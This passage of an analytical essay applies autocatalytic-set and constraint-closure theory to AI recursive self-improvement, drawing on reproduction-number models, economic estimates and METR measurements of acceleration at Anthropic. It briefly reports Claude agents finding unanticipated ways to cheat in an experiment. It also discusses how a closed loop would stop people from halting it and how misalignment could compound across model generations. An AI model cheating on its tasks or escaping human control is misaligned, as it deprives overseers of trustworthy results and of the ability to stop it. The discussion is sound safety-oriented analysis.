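| 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.6 | +2.4% − 4% = −1.6% |

The models are equally helpful in all three rows. In the second row, the laboratory makes better use of their output than in the first, for example by clearing a backlog of code waiting for human review, and this alone takes it over the threshold. In the third row, research is twice as hard to advance, so the laboratory drops back below the threshold even though nothing else has changed.

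Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but it differs from catalytic closure. χ can be high in a laboratory where people check every result, if they check quickly and well, and low in a fully automatic one if most of its results turn out to be wrong. A loop can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Hintze's tiny self-replicating models keep their loop going without people, but they never improve, so they have no gains to amplify. A company whose researchers choose all the aims fails the RAF test when we exclude people, yet its R could be above 1.

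### How fast and for how long

A laboratory that doubles its spending does research faster but also uses up the easy discoveries faster. In Burtsev's basic model the two effects cancel, so extra money, staff or computing speeds up progress without changing R. These resources can still affect R indirectly, for example if more computing lets a laboratory test more of its models' ideas and so raises χ.

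The length of a development cycle limits how quickly gains can build up. A better model can't help with research until somebody has trained, checked and deployed it. Let τ (tau) be the time this takes. However fast the research itself is, a gain can multiply by R only about once in each period τ, so its growth rate can't exceed

ln R / τ.

With R = 1.2 and a cycle of six months, this comes to 0.36 a year, and a gain takes 1.9 years to double. Cutting the cycle to three months halves the doubling time. Beyond a certain point, spending more on research no longer helps, so a laboratory that wants faster amplification has to shorten the cycle or raise R.

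Amplification may also be temporary. Burtsev supposes that each approach to AI has a limit and that research gets harder as capability approaches it. He places human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there, then varies only the recursive gain:

| Recursive gain (a) | Reproduction number | Years to halfway | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | Always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
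| 3 | Slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 15 | Above 1 past both points | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit surveys of experts and nobody has measured a or σ. The rows are more useful for comparison. In the second row, the loop never reaches the threshold but still brings the 80% point forward by 22 years. In the third, R starts at 0.75, rises just above 1 as χ improves, and falls below 1 again well before the halfway point. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away and start another period of amplification.

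Hardware can hold progress back even when R is high. In one scenario, Burtsev assumes that the 80% point needs 100 times as much computing capacity as the halfway point, and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. A developer that reached the halfway point with just enough capacity would then have to wait about 18 years to reach the 80% point, however good its research was. If capacity instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has recently, the wait would be about four years.

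### Amplification across laboratories

Laboratories also learn from one another through published papers, shared software, staff who change jobs and access to each other's models. Suppose there are two, and an improvement worth 1 at either of them leads in the next cycle to an improvement worth 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory is below the threshold on its own. We can follow what happens when laboratory A makes a single improvement:

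| Cycle | Gain at A | Gain at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

The total grows by 10% each cycle, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Without the exchange, only 3% of A's original gain would be left after ten cycles. The pair is like a collectively autocatalytic set of two molecules, neither of which can multiply alone.

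The exchange has to run in both directions. If the effect of A on B is p and the effect of B on A is q, the eigenvalue is 0.7 + √(pq). When q is zero, the eigenvalue stays at 0.7 however much B learns from A. For instance, a laboratory that trains on Claude's answers may improve faster, but this contributes to collective amplification only if some of its advances reach Anthropic.

Burtsev simulated three kinds of network. In one, three laboratories shared their advances freely, and each was below the threshold by itself. This network took 2.8 years to get from the halfway point to the 80% point. In another, the laboratories kept their advances mostly to themselves, and the leader started exactly at the threshold. This network took 6.1 years, although its laboratories put in 25% more effort and had shorter development cycles. Burtsev chose the strength of every link, so the result shows only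 that sharing can matter more than effort. But it does mean that a study of one company can't establish whether the industry as a whole is above the threshold.

### An estimate from economics

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) arrive at a closely related threshold and try to put real numbers into it. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model.

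Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves and C is the capability of AI models, progress accelerates by itself when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it has been well below 1, which is why steady progress has required more and more researchers. The second term is the loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce better models, which find better algorithms. Its two elasticities multiply because the first effect causes the second. For example, if 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.3% faster discovery, the loop contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. With a first term of 0.2, the total is 0.8, which is below 1, so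 the percentage rate of progress would fall unless researchers or computing increased.

Burtsev's formula leads to the same conclusion. If we measure capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, σ is 0.8, the gap between the first term and 1, and χa is 0.6, the part that comes from the loop. R is therefore 0.75.

To estimate the strength of the real loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

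- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing that go into research. They therefore set this factor at 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points.
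- **The effect of capability on research.** Almost no direct evidence exists, so they work out how large this factor would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% a point. Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of about 0.56, below the 1 needed for the loop to amplify its own gains.

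This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes how much faster people work, and research requires more than labour. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure is probably higher.

The staff estimates in METR's later assessment doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model, which is weak evidence of such a rise. If the estimates are accurate, that doubling would exceed the threshold if the internal model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. However, the estimates are informal, and we don't know the internal model's score.

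The result also depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year when we count every stage of training. If research inputs still only triple, the return rises from 1 to 2.1 and the required effect falls to about 7% a point. The loop would then already exceed the threshold. But research inputs may now be growing faster too, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate of 0.56 is therefore a reasonable central guess, but we can't rule out a value above 1 from current data.

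### Other loops and bottlenecks

The calculation leaves out the loops that depend on revenue. Revenue from better models pays for training computing and data, and for research computing. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up. If the main loop contributed 0.6, training computing and data 0.25, and research computing 0.2, the total would be 1.05, and progress would accelerate even though no loop was strong enough alone. They expect the economic loops to be slower, because building data centres takes longer than changing software.

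Bottlenecks limit how much the loop can amplify its gains. Suppose a training run spends 50 hours on each of two processes and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times faster cuts the run from 100 hours to 55, but making it a hundred times faster only cuts it to 50.5. Gains come quickly at first and then almost stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Progress could also stall if new algorithms only work well with more computing power than developers have, or if AI agents need more experiments than the available chips can run.

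A METR experiment found a spurt of this kind when AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This was a single run on a small model that people had already worked on intensively, so progress may level off later in a company's own research.

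The acceleration might also be narrow. Optimising algorithms has a clear score, and models could get better at it without getting better at work that is harder to check. The loop needs only the ability to optimise algorithms, so AI research could speed up sharply while the effect on the rest of the economy lagged behind.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

Until the autumn of 2026, most published assessments were cautious. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said in July that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its research staff, and repeated in August that its models had not reached the threshold. In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the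 loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he added that forecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

Later measurements, however, suggest that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a card for a Haiku model at about 1.7. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raises the figure to about 1.9. METR's November report compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its best guess was that the pace had doubled, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

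The internal models make a large difference to this result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. METR also had scores for three internal models that were better than any Anthropic had released, and those scores make a lasting change look more likely. But they cover only work that is easy to measure, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) accordingly limits the doubling to "certain tasks".

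METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez explains that METR's researchers considered other causes first. Anthropic was using more computing, but they concluded that this was not the source. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of this reasoning, which is the part of the report that bears most directly on the loop.

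If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is slightly less than two years of progress in one year. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The evidence gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which is compatible with either view. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse writes that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

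### Why a doubled pace does not show amplification

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress. A loop can double that speed while staying well below the amplification threshold, above which each gain causes a larger one.

Suppose a developer's staff and computing grow at a steady rate and R stays constant below 1. Every advance makes further research harder, and the better models make up for a fraction R of that added difficulty. The growth in staff and computing has to cover only the remaining 1 − R, so it can support 1/(1 − R) times as much progress each year as it could without the loop.

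| R | Eventual pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No steady pace, because progress keeps speeding up |

By this formula, Naam's reading implies an R of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress at most 1.25 times as fast. METR's later estimate that AI makes progress about 1.8 times as fast corresponds to an R of 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues calculate an R of 0.56, which would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. METR's estimate is fairly close to theirs and suggests that Naam's is too low, though the bottom of METR's range is compatible with his.

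Progress in a loop above the threshold would also double at some point. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether the pace levels off or keeps rising. METR had only about a year of data from after the trend changed. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence that R could keep rising, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

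Slow progress wouldn't show that the loop is below the threshold either. With R = 1.05 and a six-month cycle, a gain would take at least seven years to double. In its first few years, such a loop would be very hard to distinguish from one with R = 0.95.

A better test would measure how much each new model adds to research when everything else stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity, which a company could run by randomly choosing which of its researchers get a newer model. They also ask companies to publish how much of their research spending goes on staff, on experiments and on running AI models.

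Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI instead published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and proposed that other companies do the same to track the pace of AI development. This would make it easier to compare the speed of progress between companies. But perplexity can improve either because a company's models have become better researchers or because it is running many more of them. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because OpenAI has increased the share of its computing used for coding models 100-fold.

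## Is catalytic closure enough for a self-maintaining whole?

Catalytic closure is not enough for a self-maintaining whole, because a network that can make its members from food may still not keep itself in working order. An AI pipeline renews some of the things it depends on, such as its training code, but people have to repair and replace its chips.

Kauffman himself later asked for more than catalysis. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out that the theory of autocatalytic sets leaves out membranes, spatial arrangement and any explicit account of how reactions that release energy drive those that need it. Kauffman tentatively proposed the "autonomous agent", a system that reproduces itself and performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle. An engine completes such a cycle when it does work and returns to its starting state.

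### Work, constraints and Kantian wholes

Kauffman (2022), in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems*, uses a cannon to explain why work needs a constraint, something that channels the release of energy. If gunpowder explodes in the open, the hot gas spreads in every direction. Inside a cannon, the gas can expand only along the barrel, so it drives the cannonball out. But making the cannon also took work, as making constraints often does.

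A cell's work builds the cell, whereas firing a cannon doesn't build cannons. Suppose a system has three constraints, A, B and C. A channels energy into building B, B into building C, and C into building A. By running, the system rebuilds all three constraints. Kauffman calls this constraint closure.

Kauffman also calls such a system a Kantian whole, after Immanuel Kant's description of organisms. Its parts exist for the whole and by means of it, as a heart and the rest of the body keep each other alive. A crystal is not a Kantian whole, because its atoms can exist without it. Kauffman uses the idea to define a part's function as whatever it does that sustains the whole. A heart's function is to pump blood, and the sound it makes is a side effect.

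By this definition, a model's functions depend on where we draw the boundary. In the worked network, answering a customer's question is a side effect, since it doesn't help make the next model. If we add the loop in which revenue pays for computing, answering questions becomes one of the model's functions.

Kauffman and Roli (2024), in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition*, claim that every collectively autocatalytic set of molecules has constraint closure as well as catalytic closure. This is plausible for their nine-peptide set, which they describe as a ring. Each peptide holds two fragments of the next in place until they join, and the ninth does the same for the first.

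However, the claim is too broad because their definition also allows food molecules to be catalysts. A production line whose first catalyst is food and whose last product catalyses nothing therefore has catalytic closure, even though no constraint in the line helps to rebuild any of the constraints it depends on.

### A stricter definition

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give the definition of constraint closure that Kauffman adopts. In their account, a constraint must change how a process goes, and the features that produce this effect must stay unchanged during the process. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and is intact at the end. Blood vessels direct the flow of oxygen and keep their shape as blood passes through. Both wear out over longer periods, so the organism has to repair or replace them.

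One constraint can depend on another. A cell's enzymes, for example, depend on its ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins and come through the process intact. A set of constraints has closure if it meets three conditions:

- Every constraint in the set depends directly on at least one of the others.
- Every constraint in the set helps to produce or maintain at least one of the others.
- The set can't be split into two sets that are each closed.

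"Directly" means that no later process contributes to the same feature. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook. Hunters and cooks rely on each other, but hunting sustains the group only after someone has cooked the meat. The group therefore probably depends on hunting only indirectly, and it is not closed in the strict sense.

The definition also excludes the water cycle. Seas give rise to clouds, clouds to rain, and rain to the rivers that refill the seas, but none of these constrains the others. The ground and the sun shape the cycle but are not produced by it. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) calls this kind of cycle a closure of processes and gives candles and tornadoes as further examples.

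### Weights, code and chips

This definition gives training data a clearer role than the chemical terms did. Montévil and Mossio count as inputs only what a process alters or consumes, so electricity is an input to training, while data and code are constraints on it.

For each constraint in the pipeline, we can ask what wears it out and what renews it:

| Constraint | What wears it out | What renews it |
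|---|---|---|
| Weights | Almost nothing, although disks fail | Copying the file to another disk |
| Training code | Changes to the chips and software around it | Engineers and models |
| Practice tasks | Models that have learned to solve them every time | Experts, and models where software can check the answers |
| Chips | Heat and age | Factories and technicians |

The loop does some maintenance on code. For example, Claude fixed the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, but an engineer had to point it to the problem, so Claude was only part of the repair system.

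Absolute Zero maintains its supply of practice tasks more independently. The puzzles guide the training that improves the model, and the model writes harder puzzles to replace them.

Hintze's tiny self-replicating models fit the whole definition. A model's weights channel the writing of the genome, and the genome channels the training that produces the next model's weights. The box that runs the models is an outside constraint. Montévil and Mossio allow this, stressing that a closed system can depend on constraints it does nothing to maintain.

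At a leading company, closure depends partly on how people review the code a model writes. The code depends directly on the model if a reviewer approves it unchanged. If the reviewer rewrites it, a later process has contributed to the same feature, so the dependence is indirect, like the group's dependence on its hunters. People also direct the training and choose its aims, so they are among the constraints that maintain the loop.

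### Production without maintenance

Critics can object that the loop produces things but doesn't maintain itself. A cell that stops rebuilding its enzymes falls apart, but an AI company that stopped training for ten years could load its old weights and continue, as long as it had kept the files safe. Montévil and Mossio contrast organisms with computers, noting that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

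The durability of weights is the weaker part of this objection. Suppose the company deleted every model a year after training it. It would then run out of models unless the loop replaced them, but it would make them exactly as before. It would be strange if the loop became more of a whole just because its parts became less durable. The formal definition of dependence also requires only that a constraint would lack some feature it needs if another constraint had not helped produce it, and weights meet this condition whether or not they decay.

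Still, Montévil and Mossio expect closure to hold throughout a system's life, over any period long enough to include its slower processes. During the ten-year pause, the loop that produced the weights would not be rebuilding anything, and the weights would survive because someone was maintaining the disks.

The objection is stronger for hardware. As Kauffman and Roli write, "Computers and locomotives do not construct themselves". Unlike a cell, which makes the enzymes that channel its energy, the loop doesn't make the chips that channel its electricity. AlphaEvolve changed circuits in Google's chips, but the chips would have worked without those changes, and a factory still had to make them.

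However, Kauffman and Roli also count viruses as Kantian wholes, at least inside a host cell. A virus doesn't make or repair the ribosomes that assemble its proteins. If a virus still qualifies, dependence on chips can't be enough to disqualify the loop, which could be a whole within a data centre.

The data centre and the model do not form a whole in the way a cell does. Kauffman and Roli note that replacing all of a cell's genes with random DNA would almost surely kill the cell. If a company replaced its AI models with weather simulations, the chips would run just as well, because they don't need any particular program to keep existing. However, the company might have trouble paying for them.

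### Does obsolescence count as decay?

One could reply that models do wear out, because they become obsolete. A company that never trained a new model would lose its customers, so the lineage continues only if each model has a successor.

Montévil and Mossio's account partly supports this reply. They observe that the same process can look like repair or replacement depending on the scale we choose. A cell maintains its population of enzymes by replacing individual enzymes, and a company could likewise maintain a lineage by replacing its models. The new models need not be identical to the old ones, since Montévil and Mossio allow an organism's constraints to change over time as long as the organisation remains closed.

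Under their definition, a constraint has to make a difference to a process, so a file can stop being a constraint without changing. If customers have all moved to a better model, the old one no longer affects sales, even though its weights are the same.

But the old model can still do everything it once did to help make a successor. It stopped making money only because rivals improved. With no competitors, a company could sell the same model for many years without training another, whereas a bacterium with no competitors still has to rebuild its enzymes. Obsolescence gives the company a reason to keep the loop running, but it isn't decay in the biological sense.

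A model can become obsolete even without rivals, because its knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. This kind of obsolescence is closer to decay, but the loop can't repair it with its own output.

### Closure inside a model

Gabora and Bach (2024), in *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, state that "current AIs are not autocatalytic". This does not contradict a positive verdict on the self-training loop, because the two claims concern different networks. Gabora and Bach ask whether an AI has a self. The items in their network are pieces of knowledge and experience, and the reactions are thoughts that combine them into new ideas.

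In their account, an outside stimulus may trigger the first new idea. If a later idea can trigger the same line of thought, the network no longer needs the stimulus. They argue that current AIs merely respond to prompts and don't build themselves up in this way. They add that an AI doesn't fix its own hardware.

Gabora and Bach's claim could be true of every individual model even if the development pipeline were collectively autocatalytic, just as no peptide in the set of nine is autocatalytic by itself. They reached their conclusion by general argument, without running the RAF algorithm on a model. As far as they knew, nobody had yet used the theory to analyse artificial networks.

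Two years later, Gabora took a more favourable view of current models. In *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, Vieira and Gabora (2026) propose that a conscious machine would need a lasting network of representations that help produce and refine one another. They think language models already have limited versions of such networks. They suggest that when a model learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt, a temporary RAF set forms among its representations and dissolves when the prompt changes.

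Vieira and Gabora base this on attention, the operation by which a language model computes which parts of a text are relevant to each word. Each word's representation yields a "query" that determines how much information to take from the others. They treat that information as the reactant, the query as the catalyst and the updated representation as the product.

We can't use this proposal to determine whether catalytic closure is enough for self-maintenance, because it defines constraint closure as containing a RAF set of representations. It omits Montévil and Mossio's conditions about timescales and direct dependence. The proposal's reading of attention also has a problem, because a language model processes text in layers and each layer uses only what the layer below has produced. The queries are therefore always available before the model needs them, which makes the network a CAF set, possibly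 one with no feedback.

The experiments don't fill this gap. In one, a simulation of 50 possible reactions among 20 items, a large RAF set appeared once each item had about a 13% chance of catalysing each reaction. In another, the attention of a tiny two-layer language model became more focused as it was trained. Vieira and Gabora interpret this as a RAF set forming, but they measured the spread of attention and did not test for a RAF set. They present the experiments as illustrations, not as evidence of consciousness.

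### Can an algorithm be an agent?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use constraint closure to argue that AI systems are not agents. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has goals of its own, and to have a goal it must want or need something.
2. An organism has needs because it has to keep rebuilding itself. Its present organisation comes from work that its earlier organisation did.
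3. An organism also maintains its own boundary, such as a cell membrane. This lets it regulate its dealings with its surroundings and select among possible actions.
4. An algorithm does none of this. People supply its goals, and its inputs determine its outputs.

They conclude that nothing matters to an algorithm. They also argue that algorithms can't discover truly new uses for things, such as using an engine block to crack a coconut, and so can't reach general intelligence. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that computers keep software and hardware as separate as possible, while in an organism the two are inseparable.

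Roli and colleagues claim that an AI's actions don't come from the history of its internal organisation, meaning a history in which the system rebuilt itself. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model's weights record its training, so its answers depend on its past as well as on the current prompt. That is a fair point about memory, but the model didn't rebuild itself, because a training program outside it set the weights.

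The claim about new uses is harder to defend. For example, the Claude agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. Roli and colleagues can reply that an algorithm's output may surprise us and still follow from its premises. But if every surprising discovery by a machine counts as deduction, no behaviour could disprove the claim.

They also discuss AI systems that design other AI systems. They accept that the future is open, but insist that these systems cannot achieve general intelligence as long as they are algorithms. On their view, a self-training loop made only of software would never become an agent, no matter how many generations it ran.

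A pipeline, however, is a physical organisation of chips, power lines, buildings and people. It does repair its hardware and choose its own goals, because its people do these things, and people are agents by anyone's standard. So even if no algorithm has constraint closure, the pipeline might. But this doesn't show that it does. The staff do much of the work that keeps the pipeline going, and they don't depend on it as a heart depends on a body, since they would look for other jobs if the company shut down.

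### One thing or an aggregate?

Montévil and Mossio use closure to decide where a living system ends. Constraints that depend on one another belong to the system, and everything else belongs to its environment. If we applied this rule to Hintze's loop, the model and its genome would form one system, and the box would be its environment.

The boundary of a leading company's pipeline is harder to draw. Models, data and code depend on one another partly through people, who also keep the chips running and bring in the money. Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints. A heart and lungs, for example, depend on each other, but the closed system is the whole body. If the dependencies in AI development are direct enough to count, the closed system may be a company or even an industrial economy, with the loop as one part of it. If they are too indirect,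 the loop is a collection of parts that people keep together for their own purposes.

The evidence favours the second reading for now, because people would still exist if they replaced any part of the pipeline or stopped using it. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2017) considers closure outside biology "highly unlikely", but allows that ecosystems and partnerships between species might have it. A company contains organisms, so it doesn't fit clearly on either side of this distinction.

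If the loop were a single thing, we could say literally that it had functions and that a fault in one part damaged the whole, whereas if it is an aggregate, a fault disrupts only the plans of the people who use it.

Neither answer changes the result of the RAF test. The metabolic network of *E. coli* fails that test if we count enzymes as the catalysts, but the bacterium is still a single organism.

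## What would closure imply for recursive self-improvement?

If the self-training loop closed, AI systems could keep building AI systems without people, but the new systems would not necessarily be better than the old ones. Progress could also compound for years while people remained in the loop. Closure would matter most for control, because people could no longer stop the loop by refusing to do their part. They would have to cut off something else the loop needs, such as computing power.

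### An early design based on autocatalysis

Researchers had linked autocatalytic sets to recursive self-improvement by 2013. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, or AERA, a design for software that could control machines such as robots and power grids. They use the three adjectives in its name as follows:

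- **Autocatalytic:** the system's parts create and maintain its other parts as it runs. It keeps adding parts that it has learned and deleting those that perform badly.
- **Endogenous:** the system's behaviour comes only from its own operation and goals. An operator can give it instructions, but the system evaluates them in the light of what it knows.
- **Reflective:** the system has a description of its own structure that it can read, so it can analyse and rewrite itself.

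Their definition of an autocatalytic set is close to Kauffman's but omits the food set. In practice, AERA starts from a "seed", a small amount of human-written code.

AERA stores knowledge as many small rules, each linking a cause to an effect. For example, a rule might link moving a hand to moving the cube that the hand is holding. The system can run this rule forwards to predict where the cube will go, or backwards to work out that it should grab the cube and move its hand. When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system writes new rules to explain what happened. A new rule has little influence until experience confirms it, and the system deletes rules that keep failing. Unlike the theoretical Gödel machine, AERA therefore doesn't have to prove that a change is beneficial.

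The prototype, S1, learned by watching two people talk as avatars in a virtual room. In the first experiment, one person told the other to move cubes and spheres. After watching for about two and a half minutes, S1 could take either role without mistakes. The second experiment was an interview about recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. It needed about 20 hours of observation, or 8,000 turns of conversation, and again made no mistakes afterwards. When a person deliberately gave long answers, S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would run over time.

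"No mistakes" may be too generous, since the developers judged the videos themselves and S1 had learned from two of those developers. S1 also got better at a task but didn't show that it could get better at learning. The program that ran its rules was fixed, and S1 didn't use AERA's tools for modelling its own operation. It learned only from observable events that surprised it, and it couldn't design experiments. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that S1's changes to itself would be useless if its surroundings gave it too little information, and that they had not yet shown that the approach would scale.

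Nivel and colleagues also excluded the management of motivations from self-rewriting, because changes there could let the system escape its designers' constraints. Programmers supplied the top-level goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which S1 could recognise from a "thank you" or a new question. A system that could rewrite such a goal might count silence as pleasing the interviewer.

A language model's motivations would be hard to protect in this way, because its tendencies and skills are in the same weights and training changes both. A developer can write down how a model should behave, but each new model still has to learn that behaviour. Anthropic warns that the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

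### Closure and improvement can come apart

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a future in which each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement". This describes closure. Recursive self-improvement also requires the next version to be better, particularly at building its own successor.

Hintze's tiny self-replicating models show that closure isn't sufficient for self-improvement, because they can keep replicating without people but never get better. Similarly, in chemistry, *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (Steel, Hordijk and Smith, 2012) calls self-sustaining autocatalytic networks a necessary but not sufficient condition for early life.

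Closing the loop could even slow progress. A laboratory that dropped human review would move closer to closure, but if enough bad results got through, its reproduction number could fall from 1.2 to 0.75 and it would lose its amplification. The first two rows of the earlier illustration of Burtsev's model show this drop.

Closure isn't necessary for rapid progress either. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before while people still controlled the process. A large amount of AI work can also depend on a small amount of human direction. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. This is only one engineer's estimate, and the fixes did not train a new model.

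However, the work left to people can limit how far the gains compound. Anthropic treats setting direction as a single-digit percentage of research work. If it is 5%, the whole process can never run more than 20 times as fast, however quickly models do the rest. Anthropic also suggests that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For a 100-fold gain, people could do at most 1% of the original work, and for a 1,000-fold gain, at most 0.1%. The company could avoid this limit if each human decision covered more work, for example by approving a whole programme of experiments at once.

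### Would closure arrive suddenly?

Kauffman's theory offers one reason to expect that it would. He argued that a collectively autocatalytic set becomes almost certain once a mixture contains enough kinds of molecule. His argument is easiest to follow in a model chemistry with two building blocks that join into chains up to some maximum length. Allowing chains to be one unit longer roughly doubles the number of kinds of molecule. If every molecule has the same small chance of catalysing any given reaction, each reaction therefore has more and more potential catalysts. With a chance of one in a thousand, the numbers are:

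| Longest chain | Kinds of molecule | Joining reactions | Reactions with a catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 62 | 196 | 6% |
| 10 units | 2,046 | 16,388 | 87% |
| 15 units | 65,534 | 851,972 | Practically all |

If the chance of catalysis is smaller, the chains just have to be longer. Once nearly every reaction has a catalyst and the building blocks are food, the network is bound to contain a RAF set.

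The weak point is the assumption of a fixed chance. In the last row, each molecule would catalyse about 850 reactions on average, which is implausible for real molecules. Later work showed that far less catalysis is enough. Mossel and Steel proved in 2005 that the number of reactions each molecule catalyses only has to grow in proportion to the maximum chain length. In simulations by Hordijk and Steel, an average of one to two reactions per molecule was enough for chains of up to 20 units. Even at two, only about a tenth of reactions have a catalyst. A RAF set can still form because there are many routes to the same product. For instance, the last step in making a 20-unit chain can be any of 19 joins.

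Steel and colleagues proved that small RAF sets are very unlikely in this chemistry at the level of catalysis where RAF sets first form. As catalysis increases, the mixture therefore tends to go from having no RAF set to having a large one.

This argument doesn't transfer well to an AI pipeline. The worked network has only five reactions, including the setting of aims, and no product has a second route. All five reactions need a catalyst, so having one for a tenth of them, or even for four out of five, doesn't close the loop. Greater variety doesn't help much either, because a thousand models can't close the loop if none of them can choose a good research aim. Because one general-purpose model serves every step, the steps' chances of being catalysed are not independent. A better model might become able to do several steps at once, while a weakness such as poor judgement could hold several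 back.

The result would still change suddenly, but for a simpler reason. With people excluded, the RAF algorithm deletes every reaction if any necessary step still needs a person. Once a model can do the last such step, the algorithm keeps all five reactions.

The laboratory itself might change more gradually. Suppose that setting aims takes 5% of the time in a development cycle done entirely by people, and that models do any task 100 times as fast. The table shows what happens as people hand over the aims:

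| Share of aims that models set | Speed of the whole cycle | RAF set without people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 times | None |
| Half | 29 times | None |
| 90% | 67 times | None |
| All | 100 times | All five reactions |

Most of the speed-up comes before closure if the company hands over decisions a few at a time. If it hands them all over at once, the pace jumps from 17 times to 100 times. Real figures would probably be lower, because an experiment that needs a week of chip time takes a week no matter who designed it.

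### Removing one input at a time

The RAF test can also show which outside inputs the loop depends on. When the food set contained only human text, computing and research aims, removing any of them left no RAF set. We can now add a second source of training data, modelled on Absolute Zero. The model writes its own puzzles (Q), and a code executor (E), which we list as food, checks the solutions:

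K → Q, with catalyst M

Q + K → D, with catalyst E

As before, K is computing, M the model and D the selected training data. With the original four reactions, the network now has six, and aims are food again. Running the algorithm after each removal gives:

| Removed from the food set | Reactions left |
|---|---|
| Computing | None |
| Research aims | None |
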